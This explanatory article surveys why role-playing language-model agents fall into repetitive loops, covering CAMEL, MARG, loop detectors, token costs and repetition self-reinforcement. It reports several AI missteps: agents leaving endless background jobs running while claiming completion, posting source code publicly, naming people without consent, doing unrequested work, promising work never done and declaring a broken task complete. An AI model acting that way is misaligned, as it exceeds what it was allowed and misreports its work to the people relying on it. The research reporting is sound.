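# Repetitive loops and self-reinforcing exchanges between role-playing language-model agents

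## How language-model agents converse, and what counts as a loop

A language model continues a given text. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that runs it repeatedly, each time supplying instructions, a record of past messages and sometimes tools such as a web search or a command line. Since 2023, developers have connected agents so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, without needing a person to write each message. Pairs and teams of agents now write software, play patients to test medical assistants, and debate policy questions.

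Such conversations sometimes stop making progress. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) reported in *CAMEL* that pairs of agents kept thanking each other and saying goodbye without advancing the task. A loop is a run of turns that repeats in wording, meaning or action without bringing the task nearer to completion. Judging whether the task is nearer to completion may require information that the conversation doesn't contain.

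### The update rule

Take a stock trader and a Python programmer who are to build a trading program together, with a language model playing each part. The framework, which is the program around the models, gives each agent a role prompt: a standing instruction that fixes its part. It then sends the trader's model its role prompt together with the transcript, the record of all messages so far, and the model writes a message. The framework appends that message and sends the longer transcript to the programmer's model, along with the programmer's role prompt. The programmer answers, the framework appends the answer, and the trader's turn comes round again. In symbols:

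$$x_{n+1} \sim M_i\big(\,\cdot \mid P_i,\ K(T_n)\big), \qquad T_{n+1} = T_n \oplus x_{n+1}$$

Here $T_n$ is the transcript after $n$ messages, $i$ is the agent whose turn it is, $M_i$ is that agent's model and $P_i$ is its role prompt. $K$ selects the part of the transcript that the agent can read. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws the new message $x_{n+1}$ at random from the possible ones, and $\oplus$ means "append". Li and colleagues wrote the process in a similar form, with one function that turns the past messages into an instruction and another that turns those messages and the instruction into a solution.

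In this minimal setup, an agent keeps nothing from its previous turn except what is in the transcript. If the last six messages are goodbyes, the next agent has to continue from six goodbyes.

A developer can change what each symbol in the rule stands for. The two models may be copies of one model (self-play) or different models (mixed-play). Ko and Geiping (2026) built their experiments in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* on this contrast. They also varied the role prompts, casting the agents as supporter and opponent of a proposal in some runs and as two neutral discussants in others.

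Agents' replies can vary randomly because a model assigns probabilities to many continuations and the program samples among them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) defines a speaker's policy as a mapping from the history to "a message or a distribution over messages". Developers control how spread out the probabilities are with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model in principle always produces its most probable continuation. So if the agents read only the last few messages, and exactly the same messages come up again with the same agent due to speak, the run will repeat from there until something outside the models stops it.

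Systems differ a good deal in how much of the transcript an agent reads. The agents in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) kept only the seven most recent turns. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the coordinating agent received a new prompt at each turn, with a short fixed-length record of every earlier step instead of the full messages.

Two agents usually alternate, but larger groups need a rule for who speaks next. Many frameworks use a fixed or random order. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) instead borrows from human conversation, letting a participant volunteer or the current speaker choose the next one. In *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a lead agent decides at each step which agent acts and what to ask of it.

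The update rule never ends the conversation, so the framework needs a termination condition, a separate rule that ends the run. *Termination*, a page in Microsoft's AutoGen documentation, warns that "a run can go on forever" and lists eleven ready-made conditions, including a maximum number of messages, a time limit, a token budget and the appearance of an agreed word. AG2's *Ending a chat* adds the cases where a person types "exit" or a group has no next speaker. Developers often combine a rule based on the content of the messages with a fixed limit. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a simulated patient talks to a health assistant until the patient's model emits an agreed end signal or the conversation reaches 15 turns.

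### Four kinds of loop

The simplest loop consists of identical messages. Suppose one agent plays a hotel clerk and another a guest, and the booking is complete. The clerk writes "Let me know if you need anything else", the guest writes the same sentence back, and both agents keep repeating it.

A loop that alternates between two messages is nearly as simple, but a program that compares each message only with the one before it will miss the loop because neighbouring messages never match. For example, an editor keeps writing "I will format the page once you confirm the title," and the writer keeps giving the same answer, "I will confirm the title once I see the formatted page."

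A loop is harder to detect when the agents repeat the same content in new words. For example, two agents planning a charity run might exchange more than twenty messages about the need for a schedule without either proposing a date. One writes "A clear timeline will be key", the other replies "Everything hinges on a well-defined schedule", and the first agrees that firm dates matter enormously.

Agents may repeat the same actions even when they word their explanations differently each time. For example, a tester runs a program's test suite, finds that test 14 fails and describes the failure. The programmer explains a promising new idea but makes the same edit as before, and when the tester reruns the suite, test 14 fails again.

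Existing detectors cover these cases unevenly. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, part of a framework for coding agents, flags an agent when the same action has produced the same result four times, or when two action–result pairs have alternated for six cycles. The detector in *CANDID* (2026), which monitors agents that operate a computer screen, looks for single repeated actions and repeated patterns of two to four actions. According to OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection*, its text check needs exact repeats and misses "saying the same thing in different words".

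A looser comparison of wording helps only a little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts an agent's reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. This measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. The first two messages about the charity run share only the word "a" out of eleven, which gives 9%, so the measure catches near-copies but misses paraphrases. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares meaning instead, using a judge, which may be a language model, to decide whether one stretch of an agent's activity repeats the previous one "with no observable progress". This handles the charity run example but requires trusting the judge.

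### When repetition is useful

A writer and a critic who revise a letter five times take the same two actions in the same order, and consecutive drafts may share nine words in ten. This is still useful iteration if, for example, the second draft adds the missing price, the third corrects the recipient's name and the fifth cuts the letter to one page. Another pair could also produce five drafts, with the critic asking for more detail after each short one and fewer words after each long one. Their transcript might look more varied than the first pair's. To tell the pairs apart, one has to count how many of the letter's requirements each draft meets.

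Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, build this idea into their definition for agents that use tools. A step counts as looping only if the agent repeats an earlier call with identical arguments and gets back the same observation. Checking a train's status every ten minutes is not a loop if the status has changed. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, similarly count pairs of state and action, since "a repeated action can be useful after the state changes". They leave the history and the step number out of the state, because both change at every turn, even in a loop. In one of their runs, set in a simulated household, a fast decision model had put an uncooled tomato in a microwave and kept opening, closing and examining the appliance. Its third proposal to examine the closed microwave triggered a brief takeover by a larger language model, which removed the tomato.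 The fast model then finished the task at step 34, whereas without help it had reached the 100-step limit.

Returning to an earlier state is not always a failure, since an agent in a maze may go back to a junction to try the other corridor. *TIDE* (2026) therefore distinguishes a cycle, a return to an earlier state, from a loop, in which the agent immediately repeats the same cycle. An agent's loop ratio is the share of its actions spent on such repeats.

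All of these definitions require a state that a program can inspect. For code that is often easy. The repair system in *RegoMender* (2026) counts progress as stalled when the error signature has stayed the same for five iterations. Open-ended work is harder to check. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for agents that carry out long scientific projects, measures durable change in the shared workspace rather than how much the model has written. It stops a run after six turns that are exact repeats and also change nothing. If turns change nothing but are not exact repeats, it issues a notice every fifteen turns and never stops the run, because an agent may have good reason to read for a long time or wait for a slow computation.

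Where no such measure exists, designers have a model make the judgment. In Fourney and colleagues' system, a lead agent judges at every step whether the team is repeating itself and, separately, whether it is making progress. If it finds repetition or a lack of progress, a counter goes up by one. Once the counter exceeds two, the lead agent reconsiders its plan.

An example in Microsoft's documentation shows how such a judgement can go wrong. A writer agent produces a haiku about Paris that opens "Gentle rain whispers". The critic agent objects that this line has four syllables and should have five. The writer changes it to "Soft rain whispers down", the critic approves, and the writer takes one more turn to thank the critic. But the original line already had five syllables, as does the new one, so anyone who reads the transcript without counting them would see a successful correction where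 there was nothing to correct.

### What a long run costs

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Under the plain update rule, a model must read all the earlier messages to write each new one. In Microsoft's example, the successive prompts were 30, 70, 181, 234 and 279 tokens long, and the last produced the final thank-you of 39 tokens.

Suppose every message has 200 tokens, and leave the role prompts aside. The first message requires no rereading, the second requires 200 tokens, the third 400, and the fortieth 7,800. For $n$ messages the total is

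$$200 \times \big(0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)\big) = 200 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which comes to 156,000 tokens for 40 messages and 632,000 for 80. Doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples the rereading. The last column below assumes that each agent reads only the seven most recent messages.

| Messages | Tokens written | Tokens reread, whole transcript | Tokens reread, last seven messages |
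|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8,000 | 156,000 | 50,400 |
| 80 | 16,000 | 632,000 | 106,400 |
| 160 | 32,000 | 2,544,000 | 218,400 |

Li and colleagues gave this quadratic growth as their reason for capping conversations at 40 messages. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) works through a similar case in which each turn adds 500 tokens. Over 100 turns, resending the whole history takes about 6 times as many input tokens as a fixed allowance of 4,000 per turn, and over 200 turns it takes about 13 times as many.

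The figures count tokens in prompts, and actual computation can be much lower because a server can store its work on the unchanged opening of a prompt and reuse it at the next turn (prefix caching). But *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that reuse falls to 1% or less in applications that rearrange the context at every turn.

Shortening the history to save space can make loops more frequent. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on tasks that require many tool calls. The agent looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history, and in 57.3% when the program replaced older material with a summary as soon as the history passed 4,096 tokens. They counted a task as looping if the agent repeated even one call, so it did not necessarily get stuck permanently that often.

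### Three explanations

One explanation for loops between agents is a fault in each agent, such as a tendency to repeat what it has just read or done. If so, it would hardly matter whether the agent was interacting with another agent, a person or a tool. Chen and colleagues tested agents that had no conversational partner, and those agents still looped. If the explanation holds for conversations too, an agent that loops with its usual partner should also loop when a script supplies the partner's messages.

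The loop might instead arise from the interaction between the agents. Each may behave sensibly when tested alone, but one polite reply invites another, and the pair settles into an exchange that neither would have kept up with a different partner. Researchers who favour this account speak of attractors, roughly states that a system falls into from many starting points. Ko and Geiping found that two copies of a model, debating for 20 turns, drifted towards a style characteristic of that model, and that a different partner could pull the model away from that style. They measured the meaning and style of the final messages, so their results show that partners influence each other, but not that partners cause each other to repeat. If this account is right, loops should appear with some pairings and not with others.

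Of the possible causes, the most mundane is a missing stop rule in the framework, which lets the program keep calling the models after the task is finished or hopeless. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, and 14 of the faults were group conversations with no limit on the number of turns. Even a program with a limit can loop, because a cap on one agent's inner steps does not stop an outer cycle that keeps restarting that agent. The search left out conversations whose only fault is that their content makes no progress, so it does not measure how often agents trade reworded pleasantries.

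All three explanations can be true of a single run, and a message limit is a poor way to decide between them because a cap of 40 messages will end any conversation, whatever made it repeat. If the agents exchanged goodbyes from message 12 onwards, the missing stop rule explains why 28 more messages followed the first goodbye, but the models and the preceding messages explain why each one was another goodbye.

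## Endless thanks, goodbyes and swapped roles in two-agent role-play

Li and colleagues built CAMEL to test whether two chat models could finish a task with almost no human help. A person supplied a rough idea, such as "develop a trading bot for the stock market", and named two roles. A separate model turned the idea into a specific task, in this case a bot that reads social media for comments about a stock and trades on their tone. The two agents then worked without further human input. The AI user, here a stock trader, gave instructions, and the AI assistant, here a Python programmer, answered each one with a solution.

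Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers had the model invent 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each pairing, which gave 25,000 conversations.

Nobody intervened once a conversation had begun, so the role prompts had to prevent problems in advance. The assistant's prompt fixed both roles and included the commands "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The assistant was to begin each answer with "Solution:", be specific, and close with "Next request." The user's prompt was nearly the same with the roles reversed. The user was to give one instruction at a time, each headed "Instruction:", until it thought the task was complete, and then reply with only an agreed word, called an end token.

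The "Next request" line kept the conversation going, because a model that has just answered a question might otherwise stop. It also left the decision to finish entirely to the user agent, since only that agent's prompt included an end token.

Four failures still occurred. In role flipping, an agent takes over its partner's part. Typically the assistant started giving instructions and the user followed them, and Li and colleagues thought that questions from the assistant helped cause this. In other conversations the assistant just repeated the user's instruction. It also gave what they call flake replies, in which it promised to do something and then never did it. In the fourth failure, the two agents endlessly thanked each other and said goodbye. The paper gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them.

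The conversations were useful despite these problems. People compared CAMEL's solutions with single answers from the same model on 100 tasks, and 76.3% of their 453 votes went to CAMEL. But the voters read GPT-4's summary of each conversation, so a long string of farewells at the end would not have lowered CAMEL's share of the vote.

### Why saying goodbye does not end the conversation

In the trading-bot run, the stock trader, who played the user, wrote the end token after the programmer's fourteenth solution. The published transcript has one more message, in which the programmer says "Great!" and invites further tasks or questions. That reply did no harm, because the program stopped there. Had it continued, it would have passed the offer to the stock trader, who could sensibly have replied, "No, that's everything, thank you."

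Now suppose that the trader had written "Thank you, goodbye" and left out the end token. The programmer's model must still reply, however briefly, and the most likely reply to a goodbye is another goodbye, which the trader's model must answer in turn. A person on the telephone says goodbye and then hangs up, but CAMEL's agents could only produce words. Unless the program treats some of those words as a signal to stop, a goodbye adds to the transcript like any other message.

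This also explains why, as Li and colleagues report, both agents in some loops were aware of being stuck and still couldn't get out. Awareness here can only mean that the agents wrote about the loop. If one agent remarks that the conversation is going in circles, the framework passes this on like any other message, the other agent agrees, and the first has to reply again. Even if the remark is accurate, the next message may well be another thank-you.

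Li and colleagues explain that the agents could not terminate the program because they were still inside the role-play. This is right for the assistant agent but less clear for the user agent, which had an end token in the final design. However, the user agent's prompt forbade writing the token unless the assistant's responses had solved the task, so a pair stuck on an unfinished task had no permitted way to stop. The researchers also tried several prompt designs, and the loop they describe may come from one without the token.

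An end token has a second weakness: it depends on an agent's opinion of the work. The trading bot's last function calls the trading function with three inputs, but the pair's latest version of that function requires seven, so the program would crash the first time it had to decide on a trade. The user declared the task complete anyway. In another published run, in which a hacker helps an artificial general intelligence take control of the world, the user never ended the conversation. Seven of its nine instructions asked the assistant to develop a plan or strategy, and three consecutive plans ended with an item called "Long-term planning". The model's token limit cut off the answer to the ninth instruction.

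So CAMEL had five termination conditions, including the token, and they would have quite different effects on two agents that have started thanking each other.

| Condition that ends the run | Effect on an exchange of thanks |
|---|---|
| The user gives no instruction for three rounds | Ends it after three rounds |
| The assistant gives an instruction | None |
| The user writes the end token | Ends it only if the user writes the token |
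| Either agent reaches the model's token limit | Ends it late, because short messages fill the limit slowly |
| The conversation reaches 40 messages | Ends it at message 40 |

Only the first condition is aimed at conversations that have run out of content. It also makes the published data hard to use for studying endless loops, because it would end an exchange of thanks after three rounds, and the transcripts can't show how long the exchange would otherwise have lasted. The CAMEL-AI documentation still advises developers to monitor for infinite loops and ensure that every response has "a clear next step or end".

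### Thanks between a leader and its workers

Endless thanks also occur in groups larger than two and with models other than gpt-3.5-turbo. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) used several copies of GPT-4 to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Each worker agent held one part of the paper, because the whole would not fit into a single prompt. Expert agents had special instructions, such as designing the experiments that a paper with these claims should contain. A leader agent coordinated the others by sending messages to the whole group, and every reply went back to the leader.

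When the review work was over, the leader sometimes thanked everyone for their feedback and cooperation. The workers told the leader it was welcome. The leader then thanked them for their responses, and the exchange continued in what D'Arcy and colleagues call a "loop of unending pleasantries".

Unlike the agents in CAMEL, this leader could leave the conversation. Each message it sent had to begin with a fixed command, and if it wrote anything without that command, the program treated the discussion as finished and asked for the final review. The leader needed neither a special word nor a partner's permission to stop, yet it kept sending thanks. A missing exit therefore can't fully explain this loop, though it does explain why the workers kept replying for as long as the leader wrote to them.

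The way the program shortened the agents' histories may have made the loop worse. To save space, it cut each worker's history to its initial prompts and the three most recent messages. After a couple of rounds of thanks, a worker's history would have contained only its part of the paper and pleasantries. The leader's history dropped old replies but kept all of its own outgoing messages, so its prompt would have contained a growing list of its own thank-yous. Models tend to repeat what they have already repeated (self-reinforcement), so this list would have made another thank-you more likely.

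D'Arcy and colleagues noticed that these exchanges usually ended up repeating identical messages, so their program tries to break the loops by checking whether an agent has sent a message before. If it has, the program inserts a notice that the message is a duplicate and that the agent should not send it again. Unlike CAMEL's 40-message cap, the check doesn't end the run. The notice changes the transcript that the next message continues from, which gives the leader a chance to get on with the review.

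A duplicate-message check works only once the agents repeat the same wording, so it misses "Thank you all" followed by "Thanks, everyone". It can also flag useful messages, since a leader might have good reason to send "Please continue with the next paragraph" twice. But it needs no judge and no definition of progress, and a program can detect pairs that have reached identical messages with little computation.

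The system also let agents stay silent by writing a fixed string to show that they had no response. If an agent wrote this string after the leader had addressed it by its identifier, the program reminded the agent that the message was meant for it. D'Arcy and colleagues added the string to save time and to catch missed requests, but it also let agents take a turn without contributing, which CAMEL's agents could not do.

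The design had to handle a leader that stopped by accident as well as one that wouldn't stop. A run ended when the leader sent a message without the command, but as conversations grew longer, the leader sometimes left out the command by mistake and wrote only the body of its message. This would have ended the discussion too early, so the program reminded the leader of the command every time replies came in.

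### Agents that take their partner's part

Role flipping, the first failure on CAMEL's list, is easier to count than endless politeness because the prompts required the two agents to use different headings. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) searched the CAMEL conversations for these headings. They counted a flip when a message from the user agent contained only "Solution:" or one from the assistant agent contained only "Instruction:". If a message contained both headings, they assumed the agent was still in its role. If it contained neither, they called it an interruption, and these messages were often apologies or empty praise.

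By this measure, agents flipped roles in 2.94% of conversations, and rarely in the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset. The rate also varied with the user's occupation, differing tenfold between some occupations, such as web developer and accountant. Das and colleagues could not attribute this to differences in average conversation length.

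Interruptions were far more common, appearing in 26.12% of conversations. This is the closest figure to a count of CAMEL's empty politeness, although a single apology is enough for a conversation to be included, even if no loop follows. Of these conversations, 8.22% also contained a flip. Together with the overall flip rate, this implies that flips occurred in only about 1.1% of conversations without an interruption. When both occurred, the interruption came first in 88.8% of cases.

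Das and colleagues suggest that a confusing answer from the assistant confuses the user agent, which then loses its role. This account closely fits one of their transcripts, in which an accountant, as the user, asks an actor to enter some expenses into the accounting software. The actor promises to do so, which is a flake reply. The accountant apologises for an error in the earlier messages and asks to hear the last instruction again. The actor repeats it. The accountant then copies the actor's promise almost word for word, as if entering the expenses were the accountant's job. The actor answers, "Next request, please." Within six messages, the exchange shows several of the failures described in CAMEL, and no expenses have been entered.

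They found that only the user flipped roles, whereas Li and colleagues described the assistant as the agent that typically takes over. CAMEL's termination conditions may explain the difference. The program ended a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction, so a flip by the assistant had little chance to appear in the data or develop further. It had no such rule for a user that began writing solutions.

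In a later study, *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) looked for role loss in what agents meant and wanted, without relying on headings. They had one agent buy a hotel room, a car or company supplies from another, and also tested a medical consultation. Each agent had its own goals, tools and private information, and the two shared only their messages. The customer wanted a good price within a budget, while the seller wanted revenue. An agent echoed if it abandoned its own identity and adopted its partner's language or aims.

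The researchers paired each of 22 customer set-ups, built from models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with three different sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o then read each complete transcript to identify the agent that had fallen out of its role and the first message where it did. The researchers checked 150 conversations by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in 91.1% of cases.

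Echoing rates ran from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues think this may be because models usually speak for a business in their training data. In one hotel booking, the customer agent began to write like a hotel agent and proposed a package. The hotel agent accepted the package without correcting the customer agent. Echoing typically began after seven or more turns by an agent.

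Larger models did not reliably echo less. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, echoed in 11.5% of conversations and a much larger version in 9.1%, both less than many bigger commercial models. Models with reasoning switched on echoed 32.8% of the time on average, against 37.7% for the others, but more reasoning effort did not help. The rate stayed between 32.7% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort.

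Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to prevent echoing with increasingly explicit prompts. The shortest told the agent only that it was a customer booking a hotel room, while the longest added that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Explicit prompts reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. In CAMEL, the instruction "Never flip roles!" had not stopped the flips either. Requiring structured responses at selected points worked better, reducing echoing to 9%.

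Comparing these rates with CAMEL's 2.94% can't show that agents have become worse at keeping their roles, because the tests differ. A customer who argues for the hotel's profits while using the right heading would pass the heading test but fail the echoing test. The buyers and sellers also had conflicting aims, whereas CAMEL's agents shared a task.

### Do swapped roles cause loops?

Role loss could plausibly cause a loop. If the user starts writing solutions while the assistant keeps asking for the next request, neither agent gives an instruction, and each may wait indefinitely for the other. The accountant and the actor had reached this point when their transcript ended.

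The longer average length of the flipped conversations is weak evidence that flips prolong conversations, though, because a long conversation offers more opportunities for a flip. Suppose that flips have no effect on length, that every message carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a flip, and that half of all conversations have 10 messages and the other half 30. Flips occur in about 1% of the short conversations and 3% of the long ones. Three-quarters of the flipped conversations are therefore long, and they average 25 messages, compared with 20 for all conversations.

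More generally, if each message has the same small risk, and conversations have a mean length $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected length of a flipped conversation is approximately

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

With a mean of 14.4 messages, a standard deviation of about 9 would be enough to give 20.1. That is a believable spread for conversations that could run to 40 messages. The risk was not constant, because flips were rare in the first six messages, but accounting for this would only increase the calculated length of flipped conversations. The early messages do suggest that agents hold on to their roles less well as the transcript grows. This would be an effect of length on flipping, so it does not support the argument that flipping causes loops.

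Some pairs recover straight away. In another transcript from Das and colleagues, a zoologist lists three guest speakers for a question-and-answer session on social media. The social media manager, who should be giving instructions, repeats the list word for word as its own solution. The zoologist ignores this and moves on to the next part of the task, collecting ideas from fans. The manager then returns to its role and asks for a summary. The role flip was also a repetition, but it took up only one turn and had no further effect.

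About 93% of all runs ended with a booking, a sale or a contract, and the researchers checked only these completed conversations for echoing. Echoing was common in them, so an agent can lose its role and still bring the conversation to an end, possibly on bad terms for the person it represents. A pair that swapped roles and then got stuck would be among the remaining 7% and would not be counted in the echoing rates.

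On this evidence, role loss accompanies long conversations and sometimes contributes to confusion, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop. MARG's leader and workers kept their roles while they thanked each other. A better test would take one unfinished conversation, insert a role-flipped message in one copy and an ordinary message in another, and compare how often each gets stuck. The test would also need to disable CAMEL's rule against instructions from the assistant, because that rule ends the conversation just when a flip could start to affect it.

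### Four attempts to start a loop on a live server

CAMEL and MARG called their agents in a fixed order. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied agents that ran around the clock and could schedule their own work. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services, files, lasting memory and a scheduler. Each agent had an email account and was on Discord, a chat platform, where people and other agents could write to it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

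The looping experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop between Flux and another agent, Ash. Both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

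In the first attempt, a researcher asked Ash to check for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, waited about three minutes in increasingly long intervals, and reported that everything was stable.

The second request was for Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and also watch that file for changes, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash avoided a conversational loop by starting two background programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, but neither had a stopping condition. Ash announced that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

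For the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux about their recent projects. The chat system showed Flux its own Discord messages as incoming messages, with its user ID attached, and Flux thought they came from a second copy of itself. It concluded that the two were the same agent in different sessions, or had started from identical files, and publicly posted its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash worked out what was happening and said so, but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation. Like role flipping, this was a mistake about identity, but Flux had not taken on its partner's role.

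The fourth attempt came closest to CAMEL. The researcher told both agents to act as relays and respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Because every reply had to include a question, the instruction served the same purpose as "Next request". The researcher started the exchange with a question about how agents coordinate.

In the later version of their study, Shapira and colleagues date the relay to 8 February and report that it lasted about an hour, until the agents themselves ended the scheduled jobs that kept it going. This corrects the early version, which reported that the exchange had gone on for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing, and lasted until the owner intervened.

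The published token count might have raised doubts about the nine days. Under the plain update rule, two agents writing 200-token messages would together reread 60,000 tokens in their first 25 messages. If the published count included rereading, it fits a short or very slow exchange much better than nine days of steady talk.

With the correction, the relay lasted an hour rather than nine days, and the agents ended it, not the owner. That makes it an example of agents abandoning a relay that their instructions gave them no reason to end, rather than of agents that can't stop. Their conversation wasn't a repetitive loop either. Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable skill, though nobody had asked for that, so the hour may have wasted the owner's money.

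The later version still reports lasting side effects. During the relay, Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues count this job and the two monitoring programs among the permanent changes that short conversations left on the server. They conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computation. That seems too harsh on the first, which finished in about three minutes. The second is more worrying because the agent appeared to have finished but had moved the endless part outside the conversation, where a limit on messages wouldn't catch it.

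The researchers had encountered a simpler loop while preparing the study. They told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. Nobody had specified when an email counted as dealt with. The researchers first asked the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

Ash was less successful at leaving a conversation with people. It had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them confronted it on Discord, rejecting each remedy it offered and demanding a bigger one. Ash eventually agreed to leave the server, although only an administrator could remove it. It announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again each time someone new addressed it.

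Shapira and colleagues note that Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. When the relay ran on scheduled jobs, Ash and Flux could delete the jobs, and the exchange stopped. On Discord, a new message from anyone started another turn, which put Ash in the same position as CAMEL's assistant. The researchers argue that even a perfectly calibrated agent would fail here without an explicit way to opt out of responding. Ash's owner settled the matter by telling Ash that the server was Ash's and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash agreed to stay.

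## Why a single agent repeats itself

An agent can also get stuck when nobody is writing to it. AutoGPT, an open-source program that appeared in spring 2023, ran a single agent on OpenAI's models. After a person typed in a goal, the program repeated one cycle. The model wrote its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of that plan and a command, such as a web search. The program ran the command and added the result to a record, which the model read before planning again.

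A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *While puting AutoGPT's Master prompt in ChatGPT response generation goes infinitely*, describes what happened when a user pasted AutoGPT's instructions into ChatGPT. The goal was to recommend tennis strings for a hard-hitting baseline player. ChatGPT gave a reply in this format, with a plan that began with a Google search, a criticism that was a reminder to use reliable sources, and a command to run the search. It then kept producing replies in the same format, with placeholder words such as "thought" in place of the thoughts.

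AutoGPT's own runs got stuck too. In *google search failed repeatedly*, insightful_clock, a user of a hosted version, reported approving 20 steps of research in advance and later finding that the search had returned nothing 20 times in a row. The search tool may have been broken, but the agent apparently spent all 20 steps on it, which cost a dollar at the host's price of $50 for 1,000 steps. Another early tester, who wanted investment advice, watched AutoGPT repeatedly try to download the same Forbes article, even after the tester intervened.

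### From an empty result to the same search

Suppose the tennis search returns an empty page. The agent can't tell whether the query was poor, the search engine was down or nothing on the subject exists, so it reasonably tries again, and the second search also comes back empty. Every reply adds new thoughts, a plan and a criticism to the record, so the program eventually has to shorten it. If it keeps the goal and the latest plan but drops the old commands and their empty results, the next prompt will contain a plan that begins with a Google search and no sign that the agent has already made one. This prompt is almost the same as the one that led to the first search, so the model is likely to write that search again.

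Chen and colleagues tested the last step of this sequence. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B runs, each ending just before the agent chose its next action, and removed the record of the latest completed call from a copy of each. The agent repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record, compared with 3.3% of samples with it.

Agents also loop when the record of their actions is still available. In a quarter of the runs with shortened histories, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its prompt. Agents whose summaries kept an explicit list of past actions looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs, about as often as agents with ordinary summaries. In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid by finding an unvisited server and marking it as visited. It made the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time because it never marked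 the server.

Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. So a program can stop the repeated action without changing the model's tendency to choose it.

### How repetition leads to more repetition

Language models repeated themselves before anyone used them as agents. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, had a model continue an article about a crater. The model soon wrote, "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", and then kept repeating that sentence. People almost never do this; in the Wikipedia text the model was trained on, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

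To find out why, the researchers pasted a sentence into the model's input up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. For each repetition, they recorded the average probability of the sentence's tokens, the share of tokens that had become more probable than at first, and the share that had also become the model's top choice.

After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time, even in the random strings. All three measures kept rising with further repetitions until they levelled off. This self-reinforcement may have kept MARG's leader sending thanks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns copying as a shortcut. If the input contains "I love oranges. I love", the model can easily predict the next word by copying the one that followed "I love" last time.

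Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and higher in probability as they were repeated. A model that always chooses the most probable continuation writes such sentences, so it is especially likely to get stuck in a loop. By the same reasoning, a model should easily get stuck on a probable phrase like "You're welcome", though the researchers did not test conversations.

Their remedy was to train the model on repetition it should avoid. They repeated sentences from the training text until they filled the model's input, and penalised the model unless each repetition was less probable than the last. If $p_n$ is the probability of a token in the $n$-th repetition, the penalty is

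$$-\log\big(1 - |\,p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\big)$$

which is zero when $p_n$ equals $\lambda$ times the previous probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token that had a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4 at the next repetition and to 0.2 at the one after. Half of the training updates were of this kind and half were ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues report that the model repeated itself much less and predicted normal text as well as before.

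### Copying a call that has just failed

An error message in an agent's transcript can also make the agent more likely, rather than less, to repeat the failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, working in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Gumaan wrote a faulty call into the transcript, such as one with a missing argument, and compared the probability of that call before and after the transcript recorded its failure. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

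The failed call could become more probable because its text is now there to copy, or because of what the error message says about it. To separate the two, Gumaan also tried a neutral acknowledgement in place of the error message. The total change in the logarithm of the call's probability is then

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}}$$

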